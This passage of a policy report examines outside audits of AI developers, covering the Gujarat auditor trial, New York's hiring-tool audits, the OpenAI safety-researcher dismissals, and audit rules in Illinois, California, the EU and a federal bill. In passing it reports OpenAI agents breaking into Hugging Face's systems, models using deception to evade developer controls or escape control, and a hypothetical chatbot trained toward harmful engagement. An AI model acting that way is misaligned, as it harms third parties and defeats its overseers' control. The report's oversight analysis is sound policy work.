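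Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if auditors began to collude with the staff who recheck their work.

In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that randomly assigns auditors across the state. According to J-PAL, plants now pay for their audits again, but at a fixed price. A plant therefore pays its auditor but has no say in who that is. The trial did not test this version, in which the plants pay.

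### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat trial's lesson about incentives probably applies to AI evaluators too. The same certified firms behaved differently when clients could no longer replace them, which is a reason not to rely on good character or a certificate. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results as Gujarat's auditors did, and their motives may well be better.

The method of checking is harder to copy. Pollution has agreed units, a legal limit and a standard sampling method, so two competent people should get similar readings. An AI audit often ends in a judgement, such as that the risk of sabotage is very low. Even a number can depend heavily on the method. METR, for example, calculated time horizons from 11 to more than 270 hours for the same model. If auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with a second auditor, both might learn to give the conventional answer.

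Rechecks would work best on questions with a definite answer, such as how many planted failures the monitors caught. For questions that require judgement, Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat the audit with the same access, and measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

The rechecks would also have to be much more frequent. If each visit has an independent 20 per cent chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten visits has about an 11 per cent chance of escaping every recheck (0.8¹⁰). At the same rate, an AI auditor who does only two audits a year and falsifies both would have a 64 per cent chance. With so few audits, an inspector might have to recheck part of every one.

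Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because 42 audit firms took part in the first year and the job was much the same at each plant. In AI, random assignment could send a specialist in AI deception to assess biological risks. Auditors also need a long time to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of effort.

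A plant in Gujarat that refused an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, while an AI developer that has voluntarily invited an auditor can usually withdraw the invitation.

### Hiring tools in New York

Under Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must obtain a bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor cannot have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But companies have a say in whether an audit is needed, and no public body assigns the auditor.

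These audits have an agreed measure, which most AI safety audits lack. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. In American employment cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, who found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. These counts do not show how many employers broke the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether their tools fall under it. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have decided that the law did not apply and published nothing.

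The city did little to check compliance. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints, which is a poor way to enforce such a law because rejected applicants often don't know that a tool was used to assess them.

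Gujarat had a similar gap. About three in ten plants in the study filed no audit report in a given year. Rules about an auditor's independence cannot help if a company avoids the audit, so a regulator also needs its own list of companies that should have been audited.

### How many auditors are there?

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of leading AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Apollo Research had roughly 15 to 20 staff. The AI Evaluator Forum, which coordinates standards among evaluators, began in December 2025 with eight members, all in the United States or Britain.

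The field has attracted much more money since then. CNBC reports that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and announced roughly $71 million in commitments in August 2026. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round. But building such tests is different work from examining how a developer decided to launch a model, so audit capacity has grown less than funding.

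METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, while the largest developers employ thousands. It works inside Anthropic and also assesses OpenAI. An evaluator with so few companies to study loses much of its work if one stops cooperating, and a mistake in its methods can affect the assessments of several developers.

Large professional firms could supply more auditors. Anthropic has brought in staff from Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. It pays for the work directly because it considers the work urgent, but says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A firm of Accenture's size depends less on any one AI developer, but it also has more services to sell to that developer, as Arthur Andersen sold Enron consulting as well as audits.

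Brundage and colleagues think there are probably enough people for broad coverage at the lower assurance levels if auditors draw on wider networks of experts. They suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, who have many of the necessary skills.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors who look into a company's practices also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI defended its decision a week earlier to dismiss three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. After their dismissal, the three criticised the company's terms for outside assessors. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

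*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) includes Korbak's account. He wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but didn't explain what he had done or put anything in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

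According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

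OpenAI rejects this version. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. It added that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. The company gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

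Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and it has ordinary reasons not to discuss a former employee in public. But the lack of detail leaves other employees unsure which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired. Balesni said publicly that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

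The evidence for this fear comes mainly from the dismissed researchers, who have a stake in the dispute. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that people still at OpenAI had not commented, which could mean they were afraid, agreed with the company or did not know what had happened.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR, but the two signed a new agreement in November. The risk to frank conversation is harder to rule out, especially as OpenAI's terms let Apollo Research speak freely only to approved staff. Whichever account is true, OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing rules on what employees may tell evaluators. It could also let someone outside management review any dismissal that involves such contact.

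### What each remedy would change

Most proposals deal with one or two forms of dependence and leave the others in place.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Dependence on one company's fees | Control over access and publication, shares and job moves |
| Assignment by a third party | The company's power to choose a lenient auditor or drop a strict one | Control over access and publication, shares and job moves |
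| Cooling-off periods | Loyalty to a former employer and hopes of a job there | Fees, shares, and control over access and publication |
| Accreditation | The risk of an unqualified auditor | All the forms of dependence, unless someone enforces independence rules |
| A body that inspects auditors | The reward for a lenient report, because the body may expose it | The company's control over access and publication |

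Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would both choose and pay the assessors. Companies might contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million from each of the largest companies. For comparison, $50 million is nearly four times what METR received in 2024. If contributions were voluntary, companies could together threaten to stop paying, so a compulsory levy would protect the assessors better. Brundage and colleagues also suggest insurers could pay, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk.

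A strict cooling-off period would be difficult in such a small field. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of a developer do narrow technical tasks in an audit without leading it. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company and have everyone else on the team disclose theirs.

Some firms that would benefit from accreditation are eager supporters of it. Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services, as Fortune disclosed above her article. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) criticises September's White House Accord for calling for outside assessors without defining who qualifies or what independence requires. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality reviews.

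Her criticism is sound, and she also warns against standards so expensive that smaller developers cannot take part. But accreditation could favour established firms over small nonprofits that know more about the models. A similar caution applies to Brundage and colleagues, since several work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain from more demand for audits. In the Gujarat trial, which is a useful check on such proposals because it was unconnected to the AI market, all the auditors who filed false reports were certified.

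An inspecting body would do more because it could examine auditors' work directly. After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They would give a significant share of its board seats to people from outside AI and auditing, to make it harder for either industry to control the body. Setting it up would probably require new laws, so in the meantime they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent reviews of audit quality.

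None of these remedies stops a company from denying an auditor access or blocking a report. A contract could help by guaranteeing access for a fixed period, even after an unfavourable finding, and by sending disputes over redactions to an arbitrator. If a company still withholds evidence without good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw a negative conclusion, as auditors already do in other fields.

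## Which laws require an outside audit, and what do they leave out?

As of December 2026, Illinois is the only US state set to require independent audits of leading AI developers, starting on 1 January 2028. California and New York require developers to publish safety documents, but not to have an outsider check them. In the European Union, developers that have signed a voluntary code must normally let outsiders test their riskiest models before release. These rules deal mainly with catastrophic risks. An auditor could properly complete the Illinois audit without examining a product's integrations, target metrics or rollout plan.

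### What Illinois will require

Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later.

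The Act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

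The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes. For security, the company may make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid note-taking. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or access to live systems. An auditor could argue that interviews are necessary to find warnings missing from the records, but the company could reply that the Act only entitles the auditor to materials.

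Under the Illinois law, the auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency agency and Attorney General are also entitled only to a redacted copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving a regulator the full report in some cases, but the law does not guarantee this.

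Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. But the company still chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the next year, much as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The Act does not require anyone to recheck the auditor's work.

An annual audit will also cover several releases at once. A company that releases a new version every 75 days, the interval between OpenAI's last two Astra releases, will release about five a year. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor's report, and it gives nobody the power to stop a release because of a bad report. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a company's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

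Much therefore depends on what a company writes in its framework. If it promises to widen access only after 15 days without a severe case, it must keep that promise, and the auditor should check that it did. Without such a condition, the auditor has no promise to check. The law may encourage vague frameworks, since the state can fine a company for breaking a specific promise. A company can also change its framework and publish the new version, with its reasons, up to 30 days later. On this wording, it could drop an inconvenient condition the day before a launch and explain the change afterwards.

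### California and New York

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) was the model for much of the Illinois law and has been in force since January 2026. It uses the same revenue and computing thresholds, and also makes a company's own framework binding. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When the company releases a model, it must also publish a report stating how far outside evaluators were involved, but it could apparently comply by stating that they were not involved.

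The report is due when the company makes a model available to third parties, which would include many partner previews. But no report is due if the company gives access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company that calls its preview an evaluation might therefore be able to publish the report later.

California also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the definition leaves out many serious events. Suppose a developer's agents break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. If nobody is hurt and the damage is below $1 billion, the developer has to report the attack only if its model used deception to get around the developer's controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer doesn't have to report deception in a test designed to provoke it.

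The law protects certain safety staff who report dangers, but only if they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone with suitable authority inside the company. Neither this list nor the longer one in Illinois includes outside evaluators. These provisions would not have clearly protected the OpenAI researchers whose contacts with METR and other organisations were in dispute, although other employment laws might have.

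New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as sharing a core template with the laws in California and Illinois. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, notes that New York also requires large developers to register and help pay for administering the law. Neither New York nor California requires an independent audit of a developer's compliance.

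In September 2026 California passed two more laws that regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that developers do not have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. They may still have a reason to, because when someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court must treat an audit under a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive.

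The other law, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with state law without registering. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier, stricter version would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

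Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that these laws were a first step towards audit requirements. Virginia is at an even earlier stage. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that lawmakers there have asked a commission to recommend how to license auditors. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators in Illinois and California.

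### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act does not require these developers to use outside evaluators, but the voluntary Code of Practice does. Developers who sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

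Before releasing such a model, a signatory must arrange outside evaluations in addition to its own. The evaluators need technical skill and experience, good information security, and expertise in the risk they are testing. The signatory must give them suitable access, information and time.

The Code has two exceptions to its requirement for outside evaluators. A company does not need them for a particular risk if its new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. This is sensible for a smaller version of an existing model, although the company makes the comparison itself. A company may also proceed without them if it looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Since there are few evaluators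 and releases are frequent, companies could often have good grounds to use this second exception.

Even with outside evaluators, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It sends the evaluators' reports to the European Commission's AI Office, or explains why there are none. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn, and can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $20 billion, the fine could reach $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

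The Code covers integrations and rollout plans better than the American laws do. When companies assess risks, they have to consider which tools a model can use and how they will release it. The Code also suggests widening access gradually as a possible safeguard. But these provisions apply only to systemic risks, and the Code names four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A target for daily use would matter under the Code only if the company thought it could lead to manipulation on a very large scale.

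The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is used for certain purposes, such as hiring or deciding who gets credit, or is built into certain regulated products. The provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. For most of the listed purposes, the provider does this assessment itself. An outside body takes part in assessing some biometric systems, and products such as medical devices where other EU law already requires one. A company that sells hiring software can therefore assess its own product under the Act, whereas New York City's Local Law 144 requires an outside bias audit.

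The Act's documentation rules for high-risk systems are closer to what a rollout review needs. The provider must describe how the system interacts with other software and what it is designed to optimise for. The second description would have revealed the flawed target in the hospital software that chose patients by predicted cost. But if the provider assesses its own system, no outsider has to read these descriptions before the system goes on sale.

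These EU rules do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Vietnam's rule is stricter than the EU's, according to Cooley. High-risk systems there must undergo audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes.

### The rules compared

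| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice | EU rules for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The same | Largely the same | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Providers of systems for listed purposes or in regulated products |
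| Must an outsider take part? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No | Yes, with two exceptions | Usually not |
| Before or after release? | At any time in the year | No outside check | No outside check | Before | Before |
| Does internal deployment count? | Yes, for catastrophic risk | Yes, for catastrophic risk | Yes, but with unclear terms | Partly, with unclear limits | Yes, once the system is in service |
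| What may the outsider see? | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | No right of access | No right of access | Whatever access is appropriate for the tests | Technical documents and test data, where an outside body takes part |
| What is published? | Framework, release report, audit summary and redacted audit | Framework and release report | Framework and release report | Summaries, where they help to reduce risk | An entry in an EU database for most listed purposes |
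| What follows a bad finding? | Publication, and a possible fine if the company broke the law | No audit, but fines for violations | No audit, but the Attorney General can enforce the law | The company decides, but the Commission can intervene | The provider must fix the problem before selling the system |

### A clean audit and a harmful metric

Suppose a company releases a new version of its chatbot in Illinois in March 2028. During training, the company rewarded the model for answers that brought users back the next day. It then chose this version because it raised daily return by 5 per cent in an A/B test. Some lonely users start talking to the chatbot for hours every evening and stop seeing their friends.

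In the autumn, the auditor finds that the company has published a framework and followed it. The company tested the model for help with weapons and cyberattacks and for loss of control, and the results were below its thresholds. It published the release report on time and sent the state its summaries on internal use. The auditor correctly concludes that the company has substantially complied.

Nobody has examined the training reward or the A/B test, because dependence on a chatbot is not a catastrophic risk under the Act. Even if more than 50 users were seriously harmed, the harm would probably occur in separate incidents. If an auditor asked for the A/B results, the company might reply that they were not reasonably necessary for the audit. The company could then truthfully advertise that it had passed an independent safety audit. Consumer protection law might still apply, but usually only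 after the harm has occurred.

Integrations can also fall outside the audit. If the company later lets its office assistant send email to outsiders, personnel records could leak, but the damage would be far below $1 billion. The Act requires a new release report for a "substantially modified" model, and the company explains in its framework how it decides which changes qualify. Since the model itself has not changed, the company could reasonably decide that the email feature doesn't require a new report.

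### A voluntary accord and a federal bill

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and does not legally require the companies to hire an auditor.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which two representatives from different parties introduced in the U.S. House in July, would go much further. It would require large developers to have an annual audit, much as Illinois does, but would also give the auditor a right to timely access to staff and systems. The bill defines a large developer partly by its spending, so a company with revenue of $60 million over three years would qualify if it had spent $1 billion on AI in that time, although Illinois would exempt it.

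Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, whereas an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company follows its own rules. It would also assess internal use and report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

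The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would therefore have to estimate both, which is hard to do consistently. But it would have a strong reason to be careful, because it would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to make the changes it recommended.

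The bill also covers some changes to integrations, because its definition of a substantial modification includes new features that require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Letting a model send email might count if the model is skilled at cyberattacks, but probably not if it is an ordinary office assistant. The bill does not cover engagement metrics unless they contribute to a catastrophic risk.

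### Should a government approve models before release?

Neither these American laws nor the bill requires anyone outside the company to approve a model before its release. In *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the most powerful models should not reach the public without such approval. He points out that the United States already checks medicines and nuclear technology in advance. His comparison with cars is weaker, because American carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards.

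Submitting a model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is currently voluntary, and developers can stop at any time. Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. Under his proposal, either CAISI or licensed IVOs could vet models. He criticises the FRONTIER Act because it does not require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. The Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency, but only after an IVO reported an imminent catastrophic risk.

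*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with 13 authors, defends a more gradual approach based on SB 53. Governments may fix bad rules in place if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California therefore trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. According to the report, this should produce better evidence for later laws. One author now works at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives the companies' reports, and one of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

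So far, California law relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. The Attorney General can punish false statements, but no outsider has to check the tests behind the companies' summaries. Ziosi et al. accept that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a government can set a sensible pass mark yet. Measurements of the same model can differ enormously, as METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol did, and an agency without a clear standard might make arbitrary decisions. But governments already make such decisions, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed, and waiting for better evidence is harmful if that evidence comes from a disaster.

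Critics of mandatory approval also worry about delay. Sexton acknowledges that developers release models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. He would have evaluators work throughout development instead of starting just before launch, and would set time limits on decisions to block or release a model. This is a good answer if the agency has enough staff. If it doesn't, the law must determine whether a model is automatically approved when the time runs out, which would let untested models through, or automatically refused, which would bring back the delay.

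Another objection is that audits would take a larger share of smaller firms' revenue. A $5 million audit would take 1 per cent of annual revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.025 per cent from one that earns $20 billion. The usual reply is to exempt smaller developers, as the state laws largely do. But the California Legislature admits in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may also pose catastrophic risks in future. A spending threshold, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would include well-funded companies that have few sales, but it would still miss a small team that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

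The most serious objection is that an administration with the power to approve models could use it politically, to favour its friends or punish a company it dislikes. Sexton replies that the government already has this power in practice, since it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 without a systematic evaluation. He suspects it might have treated OpenAI differently, but has no direct evidence. He wants a fixed process with evaluations that are as public as possible, so outsiders could see whether similar models get similar treatment.

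His reply shows that rejecting mandatory approval would not keep politics out of these decisions. But a new approval law would leave the government's power over exports in place, so an administration could end up with two ways to block a model. Giving the decision to IVOs would help only if officials could not overrule them, and under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce would still decide whether to suspend a model. To protect developers from misuse of these powers, Congress would also have to limit the existing ones, for example by requiring the government to publish its reasons whenever it blocks a release and letting developers appeal quickly to a court.
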